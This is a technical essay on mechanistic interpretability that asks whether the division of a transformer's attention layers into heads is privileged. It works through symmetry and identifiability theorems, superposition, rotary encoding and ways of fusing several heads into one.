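# Whether the attention head is a privileged unit of transformer computation

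## How an attention layer is divided into heads, and what "privileged" can mean

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer's attention layers carry information from one place in a text to another, and each layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained transformers compute their answers, have often taken the head as their unit of study. They work out what individual heads do, name them, and build an account of the model from the named heads. An "induction head", for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it.

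This practice assumes that the division into heads is a real division in the computation, but it could be mostly a convenient way to lay out matrices. Researchers disagree about which it is, partly because "privileged" can mean at least three things when applied to a head.

### What an attention layer computes

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors in the first transformer had 512 entries. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is just the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

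An attention head multiplies the residual stream vector at every position by three learned matrices to give each position a query, a key and a value. These are short vectors, often 64 or 128 entries long, and their length is the head width. The head then takes the dot product of each position's query with the key of every position it may read from, which gives one score per pair. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask removes the scores for later positions. Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the head width, because they suspected that dot products of longer vectors grow large and leave the next step with almost no gradient.

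Next, the softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's attention pattern is the table of these weights, with one row for each reading position. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a lot of weight. Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

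Each head produces one weighted average per position. If a model uses the subject of the sentence for one purpose and the preceding word for another, a single head has to use the same weights for both. The original argument for using several heads was that averaging in a single head interferes with reading different kinds of information from different places. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of width 64. Since eight times 64 is 512, the eight heads together take about as much computation as a single head of width 512. The head partition is this division of the 512 internal dimensions into eight blocks, and the question is whether it is privileged.

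### From concatenation to a sum

In the original description the layer lays the heads' result vectors end to end and multiplies the long vector by one output matrix, W_O. That makes the heads look like ingredients of a joint product. But call the result vectors r_1 to r_h, and cut W_O into h horizontal blocks, each with as many rows as a head has dimensions. Then

[r_1, r_2, …, r_h] W_O = r_1 W_O^1 + r_2 W_O^2 + … + r_h W_O^h

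Each entry on the left is a sum over all the internal dimensions, and the right-hand side only groups the terms of that sum by head. Elhage and colleagues used this identity to describe the heads as independent and additive, meaning that each runs by itself, has its own output matrix, and adds its contribution to the residual stream. Programmers keep the concatenated form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than a separate one for each head.

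A single head simplifies further. Let x be the matrix whose rows are the residual stream vectors, one row per position. The queries are x W_Q and the keys are x W_K, so the table of scores is x W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵀ. The two learned matrices enter only through their product. The values are x W_V, the attention pattern multiplies them from the left because it mixes positions, and the head's block of the output matrix multiplies them from the right because it acts on each vector separately. With W_QK for the product W_Q W_Kᵀ (the scaling factor absorbed into it) and W_OV for the product of W_V with the head's output block, the head becomes

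head(x) = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) x W_OV

and the layer adds one such term per head to the residual stream. The formula leaves out the mask, bias terms and normalization. Elhage and colleagues write it with column vectors, so their matrices appear transposed.

The QK matrix determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what information it moves from them. In the first transformer both would be 512 by 512, but neither could have a rank above 64 because each head works through a 64-dimensional bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show how separate the two are, in which one runs a model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, and with normalization set aside, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in the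 softmaxes that produced the patterns.

The additive form by itself proves little about heads as units. The identity holds for any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that trained heads perform separate functions. Additivity also doesn't single out the head, because the same sum can be regrouped to write a head of width 64 as 64 separate contributions, one per internal dimension. Those 64 contributions would share an attention pattern, which two different heads generally do not. Elhage and colleagues also warn that heads can substitute for each other. A head may have a weight of zero somewhere only because another head already attends to the same token and performs the same function, in which case neither head's weights make sense without the other's.

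### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

To ask whether behaviours line up with heads, we need a way to describe behaviours without mentioning heads. The field borrows one from work on neurons, which describes networks in terms of features. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, but no definition satisfies everyone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it would count a mixture of "cat" and "car" as a feature. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes regularities that a network might find before people do. They lean towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues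 (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still counted the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. In practice, most researchers treat a feature as a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The network represents the feature by adding some multiple of a fixed vector to those activations.

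A neuron or head is polysemantic when it serves several unrelated functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one.

One hypothesis is that polysemanticity comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features interfere slightly, but the network can tolerate this if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues found that five features in a two-dimensional toy network formed a pentagon once they were sparse enough.

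People often conflate superposition with polysemanticity, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example where they differ. A small network can approximate the product of two numbers x and y by computing (x+y)²/4 and subtracting (x−y)²/4. A neuron that helps compute the first term fires when x is large and also when y is large, so it looks polysemantic. But nothing is in superposition, because the problem has two quantities and two dimensions. The author thinks most of the essay's claims also apply to attention heads.

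In attention, the counterpart of a feature is an elementary behaviour that moves one kind of information under one kind of condition. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the term "attentional feature" for this behaviour and defined it as a relationship between pairs of tokens that corresponds to a linear combination of heads. It also proposed attention superposition, in which a layer could hold more attentional features than it has heads by spreading them over shared heads. Whether language models contain attentional features is an empirical question.

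Distributed computation is a weaker notion, requiring only that several heads together carry out one behaviour, however many behaviours the layer has. Suppose a model should predict C after B, but only if A appeared earlier in the text. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), researchers worked out how two heads can do this. One head raises the score of C whenever the current token is B, and the other cancels that contribution unless A appeared earlier. Only the sum of their outputs implements the rule. Once they understood the algorithm, the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition", their earlier label for this kind of model, was the best description.

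An experiment in which a behaviour depends on three heads shows that the computation is distributed. Showing attention superposition also requires counting the attentional features in the layer and finding more of them than heads. That count depends on a criterion for what makes something a single feature, which nobody has precisely defined.

### Three claims under one word

"Privileged" was first used in this debate to describe coordinate axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible matrix to a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) and its inverse to the weights that follow, and get an identical model with completely different axes, so the original axes were not special. A layer of neurons is different because it applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, which encourages features to line up with the entries. They call axes of this kind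 a privileged basis, and add that features are not guaranteed to line up with it.

A head is a block of dimensions, so the word needs some adapting, and three claims result.

One meaning of "privileged" is that *the layer's function determines the head partition*. Suppose someone can see the layer's output for every possible input but cannot see its weights. If no other division of the internal dimensions into heads could produce the same outputs, the partition is identifiable, meaning that the function determines it up to symmetries. Symmetries are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged, such as renumbering the heads. This is a mathematical claim, so a proof can establish it and a single counterexample can refute it. Studies of trained models bear on it only by showing whether real weights meet the proof's assumptions.

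Another claim is that *training favours lining up behaviours with heads*. The equations support arguments both ways. Each head has one attention pattern, so two behaviours that need attention to different places compete if they share a head, which favours giving them separate ones. But later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so rewarding correct predictions doesn't favour any particular way of dividing a given total between the heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* makes the second argument and tests it in a controlled experiment, the kind of evidence that best suits this claim. The paper trains transformers on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, so the computations the model needs are known in advance, and it can check whether heads divide along the same lines. The paper notes that with ordinary text, where those computations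 aren't known, a head that makes no sense to the analyst may be polysemantic, or may do only part of a job that several heads share, or the analyst may have cut the model into the wrong pieces. However, a result from artificial data may not carry over to language.

Neither this claim nor the one about the function implies the other. Mathematically, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance, but in trained models they do. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Here training favours particular axes even though the function does not single them out. Neurons are the opposite case, because the architecture does single them out but many are still polysemantic.

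The remaining claim is that *the head is the best unit for explaining the model*. Whether it is may depend on what the explanation is for. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the units that researchers use in causal analysis, favors heads on practical grounds. A model has far fewer heads than neurons, so researchers can examine them all, and heads often encode sophisticated relations between several tokens. But the survey also reports that other heads sometimes compensate when a researcher switches one off. Sharkey and colleagues are more negative. They doubt that dividing a network into architectural parts of any kind carves it "at its joints", and they judge that interpreting single heads has gone no better than interpreting single neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) holds that an analysis will fail if it assumes the wrong basic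 units. That seems too strong for heads, since a unit can be too coarse for a full account and still support correct predictions about a particular task.

Decompositions bear on this claim most directly, because they rebuild part of a trained model from learned pieces that can then be compared with heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, compared learned features that may draw on any mixture of a layer's heads with features that must each use a single head. A single head is a special case of a mixture, so the mixed features should do at least as well, and only the size of their advantage is informative. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices themselves into pieces that may span all heads. It reports that most of the query and key pieces have nonzero weight in every head, and rightly calls this weak evidence of computation across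 heads, since a piece can have weight in a head without doing anything important there. Any decomposition also depends on its own standard of simplicity, and a different standard might yield pieces that follow the boundaries between heads more closely or less.

The oldest kind of evidence is observation of trained models. Vaswani and colleagues looked at attention patterns on example sentences in 2017 and reported that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". Such observations can support the claims about training and explanation, but not the one about the function, and they depend heavily on which text the observer looks at. For example, the head that Luger and colleagues found doing three jobs had already been studied as one that computes the width of a line. They discovered its work on years and long words when they looked at a wider range of text.

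## What the mathematics fixes and what it leaves free

The argument that a layer's function determines how it divides into heads rests on the softmax, which gives each head its own attention pattern. If two heads' patterns respond differently to changes in the input, someone who could feed the layer any input and record the output should be able to work out how many patterns there are and what information moves under each one. Researchers have proved a version of this argument, and most of the remaining doubt is about the conditions under which it holds.

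### Why heads cannot cancel

Write A_i for the QK matrix of head i and B_i for its OV matrix. A layer with h heads then adds

F(x) = softmax(x A_1 xᵀ) x B_1 + … + softmax(x A_h xᵀ) x B_h

to the residual stream. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that if the A_i are all different and F(x) is zero for every sequence of vectors of every length, then every B_i is zero. So heads with different QK matrices can add up to nothing only if each of them contributes nothing. The theorem puts no limit on the rank of the matrices, so it holds for heads of any width.

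The proof uses sequences made of one vector p followed by copies of another vector q. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, study how to recover a layer's weights from its outputs, and their version of the argument is the easier one to follow. Take the last position, which holds a copy of q, and let m be the number of copies. Head i gives every copy the same score, q A_i qᵀ, and gives p the score q A_i pᵀ. Let r_i be the exponential of p's score minus a copy's score. The softmax then puts a weight of r_i/(m + r_i) on p and shares the rest equally among the copies, so the layer's output at the last position is

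q(B_1 + … + B_h) + r_1/(m + r_1) · (p − q)B_1 + … + r_h/(m + r_h) · (p − q)B_h

Extra copies of q reduce every head's attention to p, but by a different factor for each value of r_i. With one copy of q, a head with r = 2 puts a weight of 0.67 on p and a head with r = 5 puts 0.83. With ten copies the weights are 0.17 and 0.33, and with a hundred they are 0.02 and 0.05. If the two heads' contributions cancel at one copy, they no longer cancel at ten, because the ratio between the weights has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5.

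For the general case, suppose the output is always zero. A sequence containing only q gives q(B_1 + … + B_h), so that part is zero. The rest is a ratio of polynomials in m. It is zero at every positive whole number, so it is zero everywhere, even at negative values of m that no sequence could have. If the r's are all different, then as m approaches −r_i, the term for head i grows without limit unless (p − q)B_i is zero. No other term grows without limit there to cancel it, so (p − q)B_i must be zero. Because the A_i are different, almost every choice of p and q makes the r's different too. Each B_i therefore sends almost every vector to zero, so it must be the zero matrix.

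The theorem establishes that heads are linearly independent. This is weaker than Tran and colleagues' summary, which says that, "roughly speaking", each head "plays its own unique role". Two heads whose QK matrices differ only in the tenth decimal place are linearly independent, even though they do practically the same thing.

### The full set of symmetries

Suppose two layers compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. If we merge heads that share a QK matrix by adding their OV matrices, the theorem implies that every merged OV matrix is zero. A head in one layer without a partner in the other would therefore need a zero OV matrix. If we exclude such heads, the two layers' heads must pair off, and each has the same QK and OV matrices as its partner.

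The layers can still differ in the order of their heads and in how each product splits into factors. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, include a short lemma that settles the factors. If W_Q W_Kᵀ equals W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ and the product's rank equals the head width, then there is exactly one invertible matrix M such that W_Q′ = W_Q M and W_K′ = W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ. The same goes for the value matrix and the head's block of the output matrix. So the full symmetry group consists of all reorderings of the heads, together with one invertible matrix for the QK side of each head and one for the OV side. Every change of this kind preserves the function, and Tran and colleagues prove that no other change does, on these conditions:

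- Within each layer, the QK matrices are all different. If two heads share one, they have the same attention pattern on every input, and only the sum of their OV matrices affects the output. (This also makes it possible to split a head into copies.)
- Every QK and OV matrix has a rank equal to the head width, and the head width is no larger than the width of the residual stream. At lower rank, some of a head's internal dimensions do nothing, and one can change their weights in further ways.
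- The two layers agree on all sequences of all lengths, where the entries can be any real vectors.
- The layer has no bias terms, no mask and no position encoding.

Random weights satisfy the conditions with probability one, and training could break them only by an exact coincidence. The mask matters little because the argument with p and q uses only the last position, which can read from every earlier one. The original theorem assumes that both layers have the same number of heads. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate it without that assumption in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, so the function also determines the number of heads.

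Kim and Kim show that agreement on all sequences of length three, rather than of every length, is enough to determine the heads after merging those with the same QK matrix. This holds even if an observer sees only a single number computed from the last position's output. They also give an algorithm that recovers the heads from 4hd² − 2h + 1 queries, where h is the number of heads and d is the width of the residual stream. For a layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used in research, with twelve heads and a residual stream of width 768, the algorithm would need 28,311,529 queries, none longer than 25 tokens. It assumes exact arithmetic and inputs that no real text would produce, but it shows that one could in principle measure the partition into heads from outside the model.

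### Attention without a softmax

A comparison with linear attention shows how much of this is due to the softmax. In the simplest kind of linear attention, a head uses its scores directly as weights, without exponentials or normalization, and the layer computes

(x A_1 xᵀ) x B_1 + … + (x A_h xᵀ) x B_h

Every term is now linear in A_i as well as in B_i, so the pairs can be remixed. For two heads, replace A_1 and A_2 with A_1 + A_2 and A_1 − A_2, and replace B_1 and B_2 with (B_1 + B_2)/2 and (B_1 − B_2)/2. When we multiply everything out, the cross terms cancel and the original function comes back. In general, take any invertible h by h matrix with entries m_ji, let n_ij be the entries of its inverse, and set

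A_j′ = m_j1 A_1 + … + m_jh A_h and B_j′ = n_1j B_1 + … + n_hj B_h

The new heads compute exactly the same function as the old ones. With twelve heads, this gives a 144-dimensional family of partitions, and the function gives no reason to prefer one of them. This equivalence fails with a softmax, because adding two tables of scores multiplies the corresponding unnormalized attention weights instead of adding them.

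The example makes the softmax look indispensable because it leaves out the limited width of heads. In GPT-2 small each A_i has rank 64, and the twelve ranks add up to exactly the model width of 768, so a mixture of k heads has rank 64k for almost all weights. A mixture of two or more heads then has too high a rank to fit into one head of width 64, so the only remixings that still fit reorder or rescale the heads.

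There is a general result of this type for tensors, which are tables of numbers with three or more indices. *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013) gives a new proof of Lieven De Lathauwer's criterion for when a tensor can be written in only one way as a sum of vectors, each paired with a low-rank matrix called a block. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the decomposition is unique, up to order and scale, exactly when no linear combination of the blocks has a rank low enough to serve as a block, apart from the blocks themselves. Flattening each B_i into a long vector turns the heads of a linear layer into such a sum. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) gives conditions for uniqueness that are easier to check, under which one can compute the blocks from the eigenvalues of a matrix.

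The tensor results don't fully carry over to the function of a linear layer, which determines slightly less than the tensor does, because the vector that a head reads from enters twice, once in the score and once in the value. For example, Henry and colleagues found that in a single linear head whose QK and OV matrices both have rank one, the direction the key reads and the direction the value reads can be swapped without changing the head's function. For almost all other single linear heads, they prove that the only freedom in the QK and OV matrices is to multiply one by a number and divide the other by it. A softmax removes even that freedom, since doubling the scores sharpens the attention pattern.

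In an ordinary layer, then, limited rank already rules out much of the possible mixing between heads. It does not do so in grouped-query attention, which many current models use. There, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. The QK matrices within a group are W_Q1 W_Kᵀ, W_Q2 W_Kᵀ and so on, and any mixture of them is again a single query matrix times the same W_Kᵀ, with a rank of at most 64. The OV matrices can be mixed just as easily. Without a softmax, any invertible matrix could remix the heads in a group, so they would have no separate identity. The softmax keeps them distinct as long as their query matrices differ. The softmax argument is therefore strongest for grouped heads, which limited rank does not distinguish.

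### Freedom inside a head

The symmetry group still allows many changes within each head. A head takes a weighted average of its value vectors, and applying a linear map before or after averaging gives the same result. So we can multiply the value matrix by any invertible 64 by 64 matrix and the head's output block by the inverse without changing the output. Researchers often call this a rotational freedom, although stretching and shearing work too. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses this freedom to rotate value coordinates and suppress outliers, which makes it easier to store a model's weights with fewer bits.

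Each layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads with 64 value coordinates each, or 768 in total. The linear changes to these coordinates form a space of 768² = 589,824 dimensions. If we apply one of these changes to the values and its inverse to the output matrix, and leave the queries and keys alone, then for almost all weights the layer computes the same function only if the change keeps each head's coordinates within that head. Such changes have 64² = 4,096 dimensions per head, or 49,152 in total. The other eleven twelfths of the dimensions mix coordinates between heads, and a mixed coordinate would have to be weighted by two attention patterns at once.

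Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, tested a layer with two heads of width four and random weights on three random sequences of six tokens. They tried all 40,320 ways to reorder the layer's eight internal coordinates, moving each coordinate's query, key, value and output weights together. Exactly 1,152 reorderings left the output unchanged to within a billionth. These were the ones that keep each head's four coordinates together, since there are 24 orders within each head and two orders of the heads, and 24 × 24 × 2 = 1,152. The experiment confirms what the theorem predicts for random weights, so it adds no evidence about trained models. It was useful because an earlier method for representing networks as graphs treats all 40,320 reorderings as harmless, including the 39,168 that mix the heads.

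On the query and key side, the amount of freedom depends on how the model represents position. The original transformer adds a vector for each position to the input, which only shifts the input and leaves the symmetries as they were. Many newer models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score between positions m and n becomes

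x_m W_Q R_(m−n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

where R_(m−n) holds the rotations for that distance. A matrix applied to the queries now has to pass through R before it can meet its inverse on the keys, so it must commute with all the rotations. Only changes that rotate and rescale each pair separately do so, which amounts to multiplying each pair by one nonzero complex number. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* proves that, together with the OV matrices and the order of the heads, these are all the symmetries that remain. Its proof again assumes full rank, and it also requires that each head's score matrix is nonzero at every distance and that no two heads have the same score matrices at all distances.

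| Coordinates of a layer with 12 heads of width 64 | Dimensions of linear changes | Dimensions that preserve the function |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 589,824 | 49,152 |
| Queries and keys, without rotary encoding | 589,824 | 49,152 |
| Queries and keys, with rotary encoding | 589,824 | 768 |

Rotary encoding divides the query and key coordinates of a width-64 head into 32 planes, so the head is no longer the smallest block of these coordinates that the function picks out. But the head adds the planes' scores together before applying the softmax, so it still has only one attention pattern.

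Grouped-query attention also reduces the freedom, because heads that share keys and values must share the compensating changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) works this out for rescaling the keys, and *GaugeQuant* for rotating the values. Bias terms restore a little freedom. A bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score in a row of the attention table, and the softmax cancels it, so that bias can take any value without changing the output.

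The function an ordinary transformer computes does not single out any directions inside a head. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) removes this rotational freedom by adding random, untrained biases to the queries and values, which gives each head preferred internal directions that training can use. Rotations around a single fixed direction would still be symmetries, so the method draws new biases for each batch of training data.

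### A description that does not depend on coordinates

If the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary, a sensible description of the head should avoid them. The simplest way is to describe the head by its QK and OV matrices, since both products stay the same when the coordinates change. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, treat these products as the real content of a head and propose formulating training in terms of them, but they have not tested this.

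A QK matrix of 768 by 768 numbers is hard to read, but its singular value decomposition breaks it into simpler parts. The decomposition writes the matrix as

W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + … + σ_64 u_64 v_64ᵀ

where the u's are perpendicular directions of length one on the query side, the v's are the same on the key side, and the σ's are positive numbers that give the strength of each pair. The score between two positions is then a sum of 64 terms. Each term is large when the reading position's vector has a large component along u_k and the other position's vector has one along v_k. If the σ's are all different, the decomposition is unique except that u_k and v_k can change sign together. It is the same however one has chosen the coordinates inside the head.

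Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small. They used 256 prompts that introduce two people and then describe one of them giving something away. The model should complete the sentence with the other person's name. For each score they studied, they discarded as noise the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. The remaining terms varied with the input, so the same head used different directions for different inputs.

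This is evidence of structure within heads, though the result looks somewhat sparser than it is because the rule for discarding terms lets moderately large positive terms cancel against negative ones. Singular vectors don't depend on the head's internal coordinates, but they do depend on which directions count as perpendicular in the residual stream. Stretching the residual stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would change the decomposition. In a model with rotary encoding, the QK product is different for every distance between tokens, so a head doesn't have a single set of singular vectors for its scores.

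### Does the inner freedom count against the head?

The freedom to change coordinates inside a head counts against treating its individual dimensions as natural units, but not against treating the whole head as one. Every allowed change maps a head's 64-dimensional block onto itself, or onto another head's block if the heads are reordered. An equivalent model could have any other direction in place of a head's seventeenth value coordinate, so there is no reason to ask what that coordinate does. It still makes sense to ask what the head does, because under the theorem's conditions its QK and OV matrices are the same in every equivalent layer. For neurons, the privileged block is usually only one dimension wide.

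A privileged block can still do more than one job. A head's OV matrix can carry 64 independent pieces of information along one attention pattern, and nothing in the function separates one job from another. The symmetry group is the same whether a head performs one behaviour or several, so it can't be used to determine whether heads are polysemantic.

A more serious objection is that later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) points out that infinitely many sets of contributions give the same sum, so no later layer can work out from it which head contributed what. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns someone who compares the layer's outputs over many inputs, whereas a later layer has to act on one input at a time. The function still determines the partition, but the rest of the model has no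 direct use for it. This weakens any inference from the theorem to how training will divide up the work.

Even a single head's attention pattern can be ambiguous on a single input. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) calls a pattern identifiable if no other pattern would give the same head output. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the 1,000 value vectors of a head of width 64 span at most 64 dimensions. A row of 1,000 attention weights can therefore change in at least 936 independent ways without affecting the output, or 935 if the weights must still sum to one. The definition considers only patterns that the head's queries and keys could have produced, which can exclude most of these alternatives. Still, this is another case where the output on one input may not determine something that the function over all inputs does.

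### How far the theorem reaches

Softmax attention is an analytic function, so its values on any region with some thickness in every direction, however small, determine it everywhere else. Equality on all inputs looks like the most unrealistic condition because the vectors in a trained model fill only a small part of the space, but that small size is not in itself an obstacle. Even finitely many inputs can be enough: Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) show in *Finite Probes Suffice* that a suitable choice of d(2h + 1) + 1 sequences determines the function of almost every attention layer with h heads. For a layer with GPT-2 small's dimensions, ignoring biases and normalization, that is 19,201 sequences of at most 65 vectors each.

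A problem arises when the real inputs to a layer all lie in a smaller subspace. Only the matrices' action on that subspace then matters, and two heads whose QK matrices differ only outside it behave as if they had the same one. The theorem still applies within the subspace, but some heads may have merged. Something similar happens when heads behave alike on the data for other reasons. Franco and Crovella note that heads normally put their attention weight on the first token when they have no useful contribution to make. On inputs where two heads both do this, their attention patterns coincide, and moving part of one head's OV matrix to the other would have no effect.

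Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, distinguish symmetries that preserve the output on every input from those that preserve it only on a given set of data, or only on average over a distribution. A weight change that preserves the output on every input also preserves it on the data, but the reverse need not hold. So the symmetry group of the theorem is a lower limit on the freedom that a layer has on real text. The proof doesn't determine how much more freedom the layer has, which depends on the model and the text.

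Approximate equality is a bigger gap than the restriction to real inputs, because a layer needs only a small error to escape the theorem.

Two heads can have QK matrices A and A + εD and OV matrices −B/ε and B/ε, where ε is small. Their large contributions almost cancel, and the remainder is roughly the rate at which the attention pattern changes as A moves in the direction D. Setting ε to 0.01 or 0.001 gives nearly the same output on inputs of moderate size, although the OV matrices differ by a factor of ten. These are different layers under the theorem, but training that only requires the error to be small could produce either.

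Kim and Kim study the same difficulty in recovering heads from observed outputs. They show that if the heads are sufficiently well separated and the outputs are only slightly wrong, the error in the recovered heads is at most a constant times the error in the outputs. But the constant depends on the layer and the queries. They prove with a two-head example that no single constant works for all layers if the QK matrices are only required to differ. So the partition matters in practice only if the heads' patterns differ by a reasonable margin on the inputs the model actually receives.

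The theorem also concerns one layer at a time, and a whole model's output gives less information than the outputs of its individual layers. Henry and colleagues describe the symmetries of deep networks built from linear attention with one head per layer. These include changes to one layer that the next layer undoes. For deep networks with a softmax, they offer a conjecture supported by numerical tests. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* reports that nobody has yet characterized all the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

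The same paper tests how much of the difference between trained models the known symmetries explain. The researchers retrained parts of a model several times from different random starting points, then used the symmetries to align the resulting weights. If two sets of weights differ mainly by symmetries, moving in a straight line between them after alignment should not make the model much worse. In six-layer models with four heads, where only the first attention layer was retrained, matching the order of the heads still left 62 to 91 percent of the original rise in loss. Aligning the coordinates inside each head as well reduced it to about 7 to 12 percent. Much of the apparent difference between these layers therefore came from an arbitrary choice of internal coordinates, and the heads corresponded fairly well from one run to the next.

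That correspondence may be largely due to the rest of the model staying fixed, which gave each new layer the same inputs and the same job. When the researchers retrained whole models, the method worked only on small datasets. It failed on the large image dataset ImageNet and on three large text datasets, whatever order of heads they tried. Separately trained models may divide their work between heads differently, or the method may only have missed a better alignment. There is no general way to tell without a full account of a deep model's symmetries.

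## Rewriting many heads as one layer, or one head as many

A layer with many heads can be written as a single attention operation on larger matrices. People who regard heads as mere notation can point to this equivalence, but the larger matrices still contain the division into heads. Other rewritings change the number of heads, and they help show which parts of the division matter.

### Stacking the heads

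The output of a layer with h heads can be computed with one large attention table. For a text of n tokens, each head has an n by n table of scores. Placing these tables along the diagonal of an hn by hn table and applying the softmax within each block gives a table with the attention patterns P_1 to P_h on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrices x B_1 to x B_h, which hold what each token can contribute through each head, are stacked in one tall column. Multiplying the large table by this column gives a column of the blocks P_1 x B_1 to P_h x B_h, in that order. A last projection adds these blocks together to give the output of the original layer.

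Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, use a similar form to study a layer's output as a whole:

[P_1, …, P_h] · diag(V_1, …, V_h) · W_O

Here V_i holds the values of head i, and diag places the V's along the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix.

The large table looks like the attention pattern of one head applied to a text of hn tokens, in which every token appears h times. But an ordinary softmax covers a whole row, so it would treat the zeros outside the blocks as scores. With two heads and two tokens, a row with scores (2, 0) in its own block becomes (2, 0, 0, 0), and the softmax gives about (0.71, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) instead of (0.88, 0.12, 0, 0). To get the correct weights, one has to mask every score outside the blocks, which restores the division into heads by preventing one head's copy of a token from attending to another head's copies.

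Removing the division would require a single softmax over the original n tokens. Suppose one head gives two tokens the scores (2, 0) and another gives them (0, 2). Separate softmaxes produce weights of about (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88). If the heads move different information, the layer gets the first head's kind mostly from the first token and the second head's kind mostly from the second. Adding the scores gives (2, 2), which one softmax converts to (0.5, 0.5), so both kinds come equally from both tokens. Scores of (5, 0) and (0, 5) would give the same even split, although the two heads' scores differ much more.

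### One softmax over combinations of tokens

A single softmax over pairs of tokens can reproduce both heads exactly. Each pair's score is the first head's score for its first token plus the second head's score for its second token, and the values are added in the same way. In the example, the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) have scores of 2, 4, 0 and 2, which become weights of about 0.105, 0.776, 0.014 and 0.105. The pairs that start with token 1 have a total weight of 0.88, which is the first head's weight on token 1. The pairs that end with token 2 also total 0.88, which is the second head's weight on token 2. This method needs a score for every combination of tokens, so twelve heads attending to 1,000 tokens would need 1,000¹², or 10³⁶, scores.

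Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion of Softmax Attention Heads Can Require Exponentially Many Atoms*, asked whether a better choice of keys and values could avoid this growth. They keep the keys and values fixed and vary only the query q. Their example has d heads, each reading two entries, whose outputs add up to

σ(q_1) + … + σ(q_d), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The d separate heads use 2d entries in total, while a single softmax provably needs at least 2ᵈ, whatever its keys and values. For twelve heads, that is at least 4,096 entries instead of 24.

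The proof scales up the query q in one direction. A softmax then puts nearly all its weight on the entry with the highest score, so its output approaches that entry's value, while the sum above approaches the number of positive coordinates in q. Each entry has the highest score throughout a convex region of directions. If that region contained both positive and negative values of some q_j, the entry's fixed value would have to match two different counts. So each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs needs its own entry.

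The same bound holds for approximations with a fixed error below one half if they must work for arbitrarily large queries. When query size is limited, an approximation can be very small. Usami and colleagues describe a scaled average of 16 such heads that takes 65,536 entries to reproduce exactly for queries of length at most one. The function varies so little on those queries that the constant 1/2 approximates it to within 0.016.

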